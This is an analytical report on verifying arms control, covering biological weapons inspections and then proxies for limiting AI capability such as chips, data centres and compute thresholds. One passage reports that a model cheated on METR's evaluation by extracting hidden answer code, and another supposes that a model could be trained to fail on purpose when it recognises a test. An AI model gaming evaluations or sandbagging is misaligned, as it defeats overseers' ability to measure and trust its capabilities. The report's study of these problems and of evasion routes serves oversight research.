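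Sixty of the 66 were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away.

Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip made it possible to work out the date. A diary showed that the classes began on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the line of the strip for most of that day, but in fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of April. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after that Monday.

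Bad meat could not easily explain this pattern, because the cases would then have followed where the meat was sold rather than the direction of the wind. Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April. They estimated the amount at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, which is too little for any inspector to find missing from a factory's accounts.

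The map could not show what the spores were for. Officials at the site told the Russian press that they had been developing a vaccine, which the BWC allows, and the researchers did not settle what the work was or what caused the leak. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who had moved to the United States, later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He had not witnessed the accident, but his account fits the map.

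### Defectors, visits and the trilateral process

By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had gathered much intelligence on Soviet biological weapons, but not enough to make their leaders act. That changed in late 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He could describe the programme from the inside and name the institutes involved. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with this information, and in 1990 he invited a joint British and American team to visit.

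The two sides first had to agree on how many sites the team would see, how long it would stay, where each site's boundaries lay and what the visitors could record. These talks gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up the laboratories and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the team visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts kept the team out of parts of the main building, including the plague laboratories and aerosol test chambers.

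The visitors still left convinced that the programme was offensive. Pasechnik had told them what to look for, so they could learn something even from a locked door. An uninformed visitor could have mistaken the institutes for large medical research centres.

Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, was now president of Russia. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted the military's part in the outbreak. That September Russia, Britain and the United States announced an agreement that let experts visit civilian biological sites and, later, military ones. Experts visited several more civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts visited British and American sites in return.

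The process stopped in 1996 because Russia would not open its military laboratories. These mattered most because Compound 19 belonged to the army, not Biopreparat. Russia wanted equal rights to inspect its partners, and the three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites. Russia also never gave a full account of the Soviet programme or of what it had inherited.

Britain and the United States had little means of compelling Russia to cooperate. Their agreement was a political promise with no penalty for breaking it, and both governments had other things to settle with a weak and friendly Russia, including the safety of its nuclear weapons. In April 2002 the US government still would not certify that Russia was complying with the BWC.

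### Are biological weapons unverifiable?

The four investigations differed widely in what the inspectors could do.

| | Iraq, 1991–98 | Iraq, 2002–03 | Sverdlovsk, 1992–93 | Soviet Union and Russia, 1991–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any site, often after obstruction | Any site | The city, but no interviews in Compound 19 | Agreed civilian sites, no military ones |
| Legal powers | Binding UN resolutions and sanctions | Binding UN resolutions and sanctions | None | A political agreement |
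| Outside evidence | Suppliers' records, then a defection | Mostly UNSCOM's old files | Weather records, graves, autopsy notes | Defectors |
| Host's cooperation | Denial, forgery, partial admissions | Access, but few new records | Local help, records confiscated | Partial, then refusal |
| Result | Programme exposed, its end unproven | No stock found, gap unresolved | Source and date found, purpose unknown | Programme exposed, no full account |

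On a single visit, a vaccine plant can look just like a weapons plant. openDemocracy lists this objection among the reasons the United States rejected the BWC protocol. Even with cameras inside Al Hakam, UNSCOM could not prove from the footage what the plant was.

But inspectors and scientists exposed both programmes by comparing each government's story with evidence it did not control. Iraq could forge a hospital's paperwork but not a foreign company's sales records. At Sverdlovsk, weather data remained available even though the KGB could confiscate medical files. Strong legal powers helped in Iraq, mainly because sanctions gave the government a reason to keep answering questions. A small group of academics with no such powers refuted the official explanation at Sverdlovsk, but they did not publish until 15 years after the outbreak.

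The growth-medium method would be much weaker in a country with a large biotechnology industry. Iraq's hospitals used so little medium that 39 tonnes stood out clearly. Suppose a country's industry uses 10,000 tonnes a year and its records are accurate to within 1%. The records could then be off by 100 tonnes, so an extra 39 tonnes would not be detectable. A country that made its own medium would also have no foreign suppliers for inspectors to ask.

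Inspectors can find a large state biological weapons programme, given years of work and a source the state cannot silence, so the claim that nobody can verify a ban on these weapons is too strong. Nobody has shown that inspectors could find a small programme, and we cannot tell from the known cases how many others have escaped notice. The claim is much closer to the truth when a government says it has stopped. After Iraq admitted to its programme, UNSCOM spent more than three years trying and failing to confirm that the programme had ended, although the Iraq Survey Group's findings suggest that Iraq's weapons were already gone.

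## What do states have in place of biological inspections?

BWC members are supposed to send each other forms about their laboratories every year, but nobody checks the forms. A member that suspects a violation can ask for a meeting or complain to the UN Security Council. After a suspected attack, any government can ask the UN Secretary-General to send investigators. Some members also invite foreign experts to visit. Members have been negotiating since 2023 over what to add to these measures, and in 2025 the United States proposed using artificial intelligence.

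### The annual forms

The treaty's yearly reports are called confidence-building measures. Members agreed on them in 1986, added to them in 1991 and last revised the forms in 2011. Each member should report by 15 April on the previous calendar year. The treaty text does not mention the reports, so the duty to send them is political, and a member that never sends one faces no penalty.

| Form | What the government reports |
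|---|---|
| A | Laboratories with the highest level of containment, and biodefence programmes |
| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern |
| C | Its policy on publishing biological research |
| E | Laws and regulations, including export controls |
| F | Offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 |
| G | Plants that make vaccines for people |

(Form D, on contacts between scientists, disappeared in the 2011 revision.)

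Roughly a hundred members, a little over half, have sent reports in recent years, up from about a third in the early 2000s. Only a few dozen make them public. The others share theirs only with governments, so independent researchers cannot compare those reports with published papers or company records.

A missing report is not strong evidence that a government is hiding something, because many of the governments that do not report have small health or foreign ministries and no biodefence programme to describe. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) attributes the gap mainly to a shortage of staff and know-how. It proposes training courses, a network of experts to help with the forms, and permission to send partial reports as a first step. These measures should lead more governments to report, but they would not address the problem of governments that submit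 complete but false reports.

The Soviet Union began sending reports in 1987 without disclosing its offensive programme, although Biopreparat then employed thousands of people on weapons work. Other members had no right to visit the places it listed or to look for places it had left out. Russia's report for 1992 admitted to a past offensive programme, though not in full, and by then defectors had already described it. The American omissions that came to light in 2001 were much smaller, but they show that a government can leave out secret work even when it believes the work is legal.

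The forms also miss some sites that could be used for weapons work. A factory like Al Hakam, which Iraq passed off as an animal-feed plant, would appear on none of them unless the government admitted its purpose, because it neither made human vaccines nor was a high-containment laboratory. Form G would cover a vaccine plant that a government had converted to weapons work, but not a converted brewery or pesticide plant.

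Still, an unchecked report is better than no report, because it commits a government to a written statement that others can later compare with a sales record or a defector's account. Reports also help governments that have no intention of cheating, since a new high-containment laboratory is less alarming if neighbouring states read about it on Form A before they see it in satellite images. But reports cannot reassure a government that already distrusts the one reporting, which is what verification is meant to do.

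### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

Article V of the BWC commits members to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem that arises. The review conferences of 1986 and 1991 turned this into a procedure that lets any member call a formal consultative meeting open to all the others. Cuba was the first to use it, in 1997, after accusing the United States of dropping a crop pest. The meeting reached no definite conclusion.

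Russia was the second. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it claimed that the United States and Ukraine were running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Pentagon had supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites through a programme originally set up to secure leftover Soviet weapons materials. The United States and Ukraine said the work was disease surveillance and laboratory safety. The pathogens in the laboratories' freezers were consistent with both accounts.

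Russia first sent written questions to the American and Ukrainian governments and said it was not satisfied with the replies. It then asked for a consultative meeting, which took place in September 2022, according to BWPP, a network of non-governmental groups that follows BWC meetings. Russia presented documents, and American and Ukrainian officials responded to them. Most of the delegations that took a side sided against Russia. But the meeting worked by consensus, so Russia and the countries it accused could each block any finding, and the meeting ended without one. It also had no power to send anyone to inspect a laboratory.

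The next step was Article VI, which lets a member complain to the Security Council and asks that member to supply whatever evidence it has. Russia became the first member to use the article in October 2022. It also submitted a draft resolution to create a commission of the Council's 15 members that would investigate and report back within weeks. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the resolution, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

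A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even if no country had a veto. The ten abstentions suggest that most of the Council found Russia's evidence too weak to act on, or did not want to be drawn in. The case shows that a weak complaint fails, which is not enough to prove that Article VI is useless. However, a strong complaint against the same country would also have failed, because any one of the three votes against would have been a veto.

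The United States asked the Soviet Union about the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1980 but never took the matter to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation. The CWC bars the accusing and accused states from voting on a challenge inspection. The Security Council has no such rule for these complaints, so Russia and the United States both voted on Russia's complaint.

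The outcome did little for the United States and Ukraine, because no neutral party examined the laboratories and cleared them, and Russia has kept repeating the charge. The UN's disarmament chief told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine but had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. Inspections, which governments usually see as a burden on the inspected state, would probably have helped both countries here.

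### Investigators on call

The Secretary-General's Mechanism allows the UN to investigate reported use of chemical or biological weapons without a Security Council vote. In 1987 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate any such report that a member state brings to him, and the Council endorsed the arrangement the following year. He still needs the consent of the country where the investigators want to work.

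The mechanism has no inspectors of its own. Governments nominate experts and laboratories for a roster, and a mission would draw its team from that roster. The UN's disarmament office maintains the roster and helps with training. All three of the mechanism's investigations, in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013, concerned chemical weapons.

The UN Secretary-General's investigation mechanism worked well in Syria once the team was there. The Syrian government had asked for an investigation of an attack near Aleppo in March 2013, but it and the UN then argued for months about where the team could go. The team reached Damascus on 18 August. The sarin attack on Ghouta came three days later, so investigators happened to be a short drive from the worst chemical attack in decades. The OPCW had also lent the team trained inspectors who worked together all year round, help that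 a biological mission would lack.

Delay harms some kinds of evidence more than others. Samples from soil or air may be useless after a few weeks, but survivors' blood can show past infection for much longer, and the Sverdlovsk researchers used graves and weather records to locate the source of an outbreak 13 years afterwards. It is harder to decide whether there was an attack at all. Somebody must have fired a sarin rocket, but an outbreak may be natural, accidental or deliberate, and a government has to ask for an investigation before it knows which. RAND, an American research institute, has run a tabletop exercise on this kind of ambiguity and was due to present the findings to BWC delegates in August 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

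The mechanism's main limit is that it covers only the use of weapons. A state that builds a weapon and stores it breaks the BWC, but the Secretary-General cannot use the mechanism to investigate it. The mechanism would not have covered the main part of Russia's complaint, which was about what Ukrainian laboratories were developing.

### Visits by invitation

Some members have voluntarily invited experts from other countries to peer reviews, where the visitors discuss how the host government carries out the treaty and sometimes tour a laboratory. France held the first in Paris in December 2013. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg reviewed one another in 2015, and other members have since held reviews or transparency visits.

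In November 2018 Georgia let a group of foreign experts tour the Lugar Center, a laboratory in Tbilisi built with American money, and question its staff. Russia had accused the center of secret weapons work. The experts reported seeing nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes, but Russia continued its accusations.

These exercises have shown that outsiders can spend a day or two in a sensitive laboratory without causing serious problems, and that hosts learn about gaps in their own rules. They are not evidence that visitors would detect a violation, because the host picks the site, the date and usually the visitors. A government with something to hide would either not volunteer or offer a different laboratory.

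The 2025 draft would set up an online platform where members can share lessons from voluntary visits, but it notes that such activities "are not a substitute for verification". A separate paragraph encourages members to run trials of actual verification measures with industry and to submit the results. If some of those trials included planted violations, the results could finally be used to estimate a detection rate.

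### The Working Group's draft

The 2022 review conference set up the Working Group on the strengthening of the Convention, open to all members, and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. Verification was one of its seven topics. In its statement *BTWC Working Group*, the Dutch government credits the group with reviving a discussion that had been stalled for two decades, since the 2001 protocol collapsed.

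The chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, has worked from a single draft report. Green marks text that members have agreed in formal session, and yellow marks text they have agreed informally (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). About half the text was green in December 2025, according to CBW Events. At the February 2026 session, the share marked green or yellow rose from roughly 60% to 75% (CBW Events, *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*, 2026). Meyer put that share at 93.5% on 21 August, at the end of the ninth session, according to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

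Adopting the draft would create two new bodies. One would promote cooperation and assistance in peaceful biology, which matters most to developing countries. The other would review advances in science and advise members on them. In the October 2025 version, the treaty's support unit would grow to seven people, compared with about 500 at the OPCW. The newest post the unit has now runs only until 2027.

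On verification the draft creates a further working group. Its job would be to develop measures for "detecting and deterring non-compliance", and the list of things for it to consider is close to the contents of the 2001 protocol:

- mandatory declarations
- measures on site and from a distance
- investigations of suspected violations
- a possible new organisation to run all this

The October 2025 text leaves blank the years in which the group would meet and puts the figure of 20 meeting days a year in brackets. The group would have to adopt its report by consensus, for the review conference after next, which is due in 2032. CBW Events places substantive negotiations after that, and describes even those as a hope. Even if everything goes well, the members will have spent ten years agreeing on what to negotiate, and inspectors could not start work until well into the 2030s.

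Meyer is aware of the problem. He told delegates in August that they might need to find parts of the package that the 2027 review conference could put into effect immediately.

#### What should verification cover?

Nobody in the Working Group opposes having the further group, but members have argued at length about its scope. In February 2026 the United States wanted it to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy them or divert them to peaceful use. Others wanted it to cover every article, including Article X, the promise to share biological technology for peaceful purposes (CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026)). Under the broader scope, a country could face scrutiny for refusing to export a fermenter as well as for misusing one.

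On the last morning of the August session, a Dutch diplomat proposed text that follows the structure of Article I. The United Nations transcript shows that the members accepted it within minutes. The new group would discuss prohibited activities, then agents and toxins, "including quantities", then equipment and means of delivery. This is a sensible partial answer because it ties verification to the general purpose criterion without committing anyone to a fixed list of germs.

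The members have not settled whether the measures must be legally binding. The drafters of the 2022 mandate chose the phrase "possible legally-binding measures" to leave the question open. Some delegations argue that no effective verification system is voluntary. Others think a binding core could have voluntary additions. In August the United States again raised questions about the wording. The question has practical importance because the members already have a voluntary declaration.

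#### How close is 93.5%?

The members are less close to a final agreement than the agreed paragraphs suggest. Agreement on each paragraph is provisional until they adopt the whole document, and any one of them can block adoption. Meyer told delegates on 20 August that he had "no doubt" some of them would reopen green (provisionally agreed) text in December (United Nations (2026)).

The remaining few per cent also contains the oldest disputes. The members disagree about whether the new bodies must decide everything by consensus, whether the annual meeting of members may take decisions between review conferences, and who may give money to the cooperation fund. The Netherlands wants the European Union to be able to contribute, and the United States has objected to donors that are not members of the treaty.

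Export controls, which had divided the members in 2001, took up much of the final morning in August. The disputed text called on members to make sure that their rules on transfers "are consistent with the Convention". Iran, Cuba, China and Belarus wanted to add "including inter alia Article X". The United States, France, Germany, Britain and Japan objected because singling out Article X, which covers sharing technology, might seem to downgrade Article III, which forbids helping anyone to acquire biological weapons. The Americans offered to accept the addition in exchange for a new clause that mentioned Article III. Iran responded by proposing a clause that members should not use Article III to restrict peaceful trade. Meyer compared these additions to decorating a Christmas tree, and the meeting broke for lunch.

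Suppose five such disputes remain and each has an 80% chance of being settled. If they were independent, the chance of settling all five would be only about a third (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). But they are linked, because delegations hold back on one point to get something on another. A deal could therefore settle several at once, and a breakdown could leave all five unsettled. The share of agreed text does not measure the chance of either outcome.

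Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports and has talked to many delegations, says most of them support the package. He names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions, though the August reports also show that the United States was alone in not agreeing to several points.

The tenth and last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the annual meeting that follows will set the dates of the 2027 review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates are already wondering whether to move the work to another forum, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological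 weapons. The Protocol has no article on sharing technology for states to argue about, but it also doesn't ban making the weapons, so a system built on it would probably resemble an improved Secretary-General's Mechanism more than an inspectorate.

### Could artificial intelligence do the checking?

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not say what it would examine or who would run it.

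Eleven months later, the United States and Germany held a lunchtime event on AI during the Working Group's August session. UNODA's programme describes "near-term, practical applications" that would modernise how members implement the treaty, with longer-term opportunities once the models are more mature and more of the necessary data is available. This is much more cautious than the speech. The event's title mentions implementation but not verification, and the description does not specify a data source, error rate or operator.

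The cautious version is plausible. The annual reports arrive in several languages and partly as free text, and the support unit lacks the staff to analyse them. A language model could translate them, line them up by year and flag laboratories that are on last year's Form A but not this year's. It could also compare the forms with scientific papers and list institutes that publish on dangerous pathogens but appear in no report. An analyst could check each of these results in an afternoon, so mistakes would do little harm.

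Detecting a hidden weapons programme is harder, mostly because the necessary data are unavailable. A computer could in principle repeat the growth-medium comparison that disproved Iraq's cover story for every country, but it would need suppliers' sales records, which the BWC gives nobody a right to obtain. The remaining data are public or voluntary: papers, patents, job advertisements, customs statistics, satellite images, and the reports that some members choose to publish. A careful government can keep a weapons programme out of most of these. Better image software would not make satellite images more useful, because there is still nothing distinctive in them to detect.

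Testing such a system would also be difficult. Very few secret state programmes have been discovered since 1975, and all of them, including the Soviet, Iraqi and South African ones, date from before most records were digital. If developers found five cases to test and the system recognised all five, they still could not rule out a 45% miss rate with the usual 95% confidence. A system that misses 45% of programmes would recognise all five about 5% of the time (0.55 to the fifth power). The developers could add simulated programmes, but these would test how well the system finds the kinds of programme they had already thought of.

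A system that scans every fermenter purchase and every paper on anthrax would also raise false alarms. When violators are rare, most alarms are wrong even if the error rate is low, because nearly everything scanned is innocent. An inspectorate could check an alarm by sending someone to look. Under the BWC, an alarm would lead to a letter, then perhaps a consultative meeting, then a complaint to the Security Council. Russia's case shows that those steps can establish little, so an accused state would have no good way to clear its name.

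Getting governments to trust the system may be the hardest part of the promise to keep. If the United States trains the system and chooses the data, other governments will treat its alarms as American accusations. If the members publish the model for everyone to examine, a violator can privately revise its cover story until the model no longer raises an alarm. BWC members could run several systems from different countries on the same data, much as the OPCW uses more than one laboratory, but the systems would all read the same public sources and might miss the same violations.

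More and better data would help with nearly all of this, but getting it means obliging governments and companies to supply it. The American proposal therefore depends on the mandatory declarations that the Working Group has postponed, which is hard to reconcile with the United States' doubts about calling any of the new measures legally binding.

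## What could be measured in place of AI capability?

The CWC can set a threshold of 30 tonnes because everyone agrees on what a tonne is. An agreement that limited what AI systems can do would have no such unit. Researchers measure AI models with tests, and the scores can depend heavily on how they run the tests.

ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal, and people can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to save the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. Astra's best score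 was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With its reasoning setting at "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many news stories then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake.

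Both of Astra's scores are correct. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's software. An arms control inspector would care more about the higher score, since a violator would use the best software available. But even better software might raise the score further, so a test gives only a minimum for what a model can do.

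The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored these cheating attempts.

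| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It instead used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

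OpenAI had every reason to want high scores on these tests, but a developer bound by an agreement that limited capability would want low ones. METR also noticed that Sol often reasoned about the test environment, which suggests that a model may recognise a test. This does not show that Sol held anything back, and its cheating would have raised its score. But a developer could train a model to fail at a banned skill whenever it recognised a test. A high score achieved without cheating is therefore good evidence that a model has a skill, but a low score is weak evidence that it lacks one.

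### What would each proxy show?

An agreement could instead limit something that a dangerous model needs. The options differ in who can observe them and in how well inspectors could track them by quantity, as they can with scheduled chemicals but mostly cannot with microbes.

| Proxy | What can be observed | By whom | Ways to evade it | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Production, sales, location | Makers, customs officers, owners | Smuggling, older chips, renting abroad | Scheduled chemical |
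| Data centres | Buildings and cooling equipment | Anyone with satellite images | Small or underground sites | Scheduled chemical if large, microbe if small |
| Power | Steady electricity use | Electricity companies | A site inside a power plant, several small sites | Scheduled chemical if large, microbe if small |
| Training computation | Operations used to train a model | The developer | False reports, building on another model | Scheduled chemical, with a threshold that decays |
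| Test results | Scores | The developer and invited testers | Poor harness, deliberate failure, hidden models | Neither |
| Copied weights | A computer file | Often nobody | Another copy | Microbe |

Chips are the best match for a scheduled chemical because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could monitor those factories as American inspectors monitored the missile plant at Votkinsk. But chips, unlike chemical precursors, are not used up. A chip that trained a translation model last month can help train a banned model this month, so inspectors would need to know how it is being used as well as who owns it.

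Factories have also sold millions of chips already. The research group Epoch AI estimates that 20.2 million advanced AI chips exist worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could then contain at most about a million chips, which is a very loose limit because the largest training sites use hundreds of thousands.

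A developer can also rent chips in another country. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the US government issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies, among others, from getting round its export controls this way. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* reports that the planned rule would apply to foreign data centres with more computing capacity than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. A company that rented 500 chips from each of several small providers might stay below that limit everywhere, unless the authorities added up its rentals.

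#### Buildings and electricity

A large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite because it gives off so much heat. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a trial in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s look like those on a supermarket or a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

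The trial covered only a few sites, none of which a government was trying to hide. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that a violator could build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be hard to hide.

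Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Most of them do ordinary commercial work. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

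#### Operations and scores

Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk and places additional duties on its developer. This resembles a CWC threshold, but the developer supplies the figure, and Ansari reports that no government has an independent technical means of checking it.

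Governments would also have to agree on where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed international agreements that would ban outright any training above a fixed amount of computation. One sets the limit at 10^24 operations, another at 10^25 and two at 10^27, a thousandfold range. The negotiators of the BWC protocol could not agree on fermenter volumes that differed by a factor of ten.

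A developer can also get more from a model than its training total suggests. Ansari lists four ways to do this:

- giving an existing model further training that stays below the threshold
- transferring a large model's skills to a smaller one
- enlarging a model after its first training
- letting the finished model do more computation each time somebody uses it

Test results are the closest proxy for capability, but outside testers depend on the developer for access. OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without its usual safeguards and let it read the model's raw reasoning, but had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change the report's conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. A developer that wanted to hide a capability could refuse such access or give testers a weaker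 model.

#### A copy needs no training run

A trained model's capability is stored in its weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who copies the weights gets the capability without a training run, and a limit on training computation does not prevent this. Some developers publish their weights, so copying them does not always require theft.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a 1-terabyte model, which fits on a portable drive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the model, and at 1 kilowatt each they would use about 13 kilowatts. A satellite could not distinguish the building that housed them from its neighbours.

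A stolen copy of a large model is the closest thing in AI to the small culture of a pathogen that a state can grow into a large one. But microbes multiply in ordinary broth, while each working copy of the model needs its own specialised chips. Chip monitoring could therefore still reveal someone running thousands of copies, but it would be almost useless against someone running one.

### How quickly does a compute threshold decay?

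Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a compute threshold that blocks a dangerous capability today will allow it later unless somebody lowers the threshold. Baker (2023) also points out this problem in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. If the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 operations has to drop to 10^26 / *r*^*t* after *t* years to keep blocking that capability.

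| Years | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The two rates are assumptions, because Koopmanschap and Barten explain why thresholds must fall but do not estimate how fast. If the true rate were only twofold a year, the threshold after two years would be 2.5 × 10^25, nine times as high as under a sixfold fall. If a treaty prescribed threefold annual cuts when the true rate was sixfold, its threshold would be twice as high as it should be after one year, four times after two and eight times after three.

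More research can only partly reduce this uncertainty. To measure the rate, researchers have to hold a capability fixed and track how much computation is needed to reach it each year. This requires a reliable test of the capability, so any flaws in the test also affect the measured rate. The rate may also differ between writing software and designing molecules, and a single discovery could suddenly increase it.

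Some regulators face pressure to raise their compute thresholds instead. Ansari reports that the computation used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, a 16-fold increase in two years, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations. This contradicts the case for lowering thresholds only if the thresholds have the same purpose. A threshold meant to single out the largest models has to rise as models grow, while one meant to block a fixed capability has to fall.

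#### When the threshold falls below what satellites can see

A falling threshold also makes violations easier to hide. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. If a training run achieves 40% of that, a hidden cluster would reach each threshold in roughly the following time.

| Threshold | 10,000 H100s, 10 megawatts | 1,000 H100s, 1 megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 290 days | 8 years |
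| 1.1 × 10^25 (threefold, after two years) | 32 days | 320 days |
| 2.8 × 10^24 (sixfold, after two years) | 8 days | 80 days |

To reach the original threshold, a violator would need either a site large enough for satellites to notice or a long time. Two years later, if the threshold had fallen sixfold, the violator could reach it in under three months at a site that looks like a supermarket from above. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the real times could be shorter.

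#### Extra computation at use

A training threshold also does not count computation used after training. With the Standard harness and the same training, Astra scored 38.6% on ARC-AGI-3 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. A developer could therefore train a model to just below the threshold and make up for the smaller training run by letting the model reason for longer.

If longer reasoning let a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the training computation, the thresholds after two years would have to fall from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^24 at the threefold rate, and from 2.8 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^23 at the sixfold rate. The factor of ten is invented, and the real one probably varies widely between tasks. But the developer would have to run the extra computation every time somebody used the model, so an agreement that monitored all heavy use of chips, and not only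 training, would be more likely to detect it.

### Which monitoring tools already work?

Better hardware could let inspectors check more of these proxies without relying on a developer's word. Ansari rates 20 such tools and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The main proposals are to track where chips are, make chips report what they are doing, or record the data that enters and leaves a cluster.

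#### Tracking chips

One method of locating a chip relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time can be at most 1,500 km away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem more distant but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this worldwide for less than 1 million dollars over several years. The method locates whatever device holds the key, so a violator who extracted the key could keep it on another device in an approved country and move the chip elsewhere.

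Nvidia already sells a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that identifies and locates chips. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to use it. Those 100,000 chips are about 0.5% of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make location checks compulsory. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has not yet passed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's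 representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

Foster and the association may both be right, because they may have different opponents in mind. A tool that works for customers who want to keep buying chips has not been tested against a government that controls the building and can take the chips apart.

#### Making chips report their work

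In hardware attestation, a chip produces a signed report on the software it is running. The H100 can already do this with a key that the manufacturer builds into the chip, and its start-up process accepts only approved software. Cloud companies use these features to assure customers that nobody is reading their data.

Training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of chips working together, and Ansari reports that Nvidia's protected mode does not yet cover several chips at once. Researchers have also repeatedly broken SGX, a similar protected area in Intel's processors, by methods such as measuring how the processor behaved while it handled secrets.

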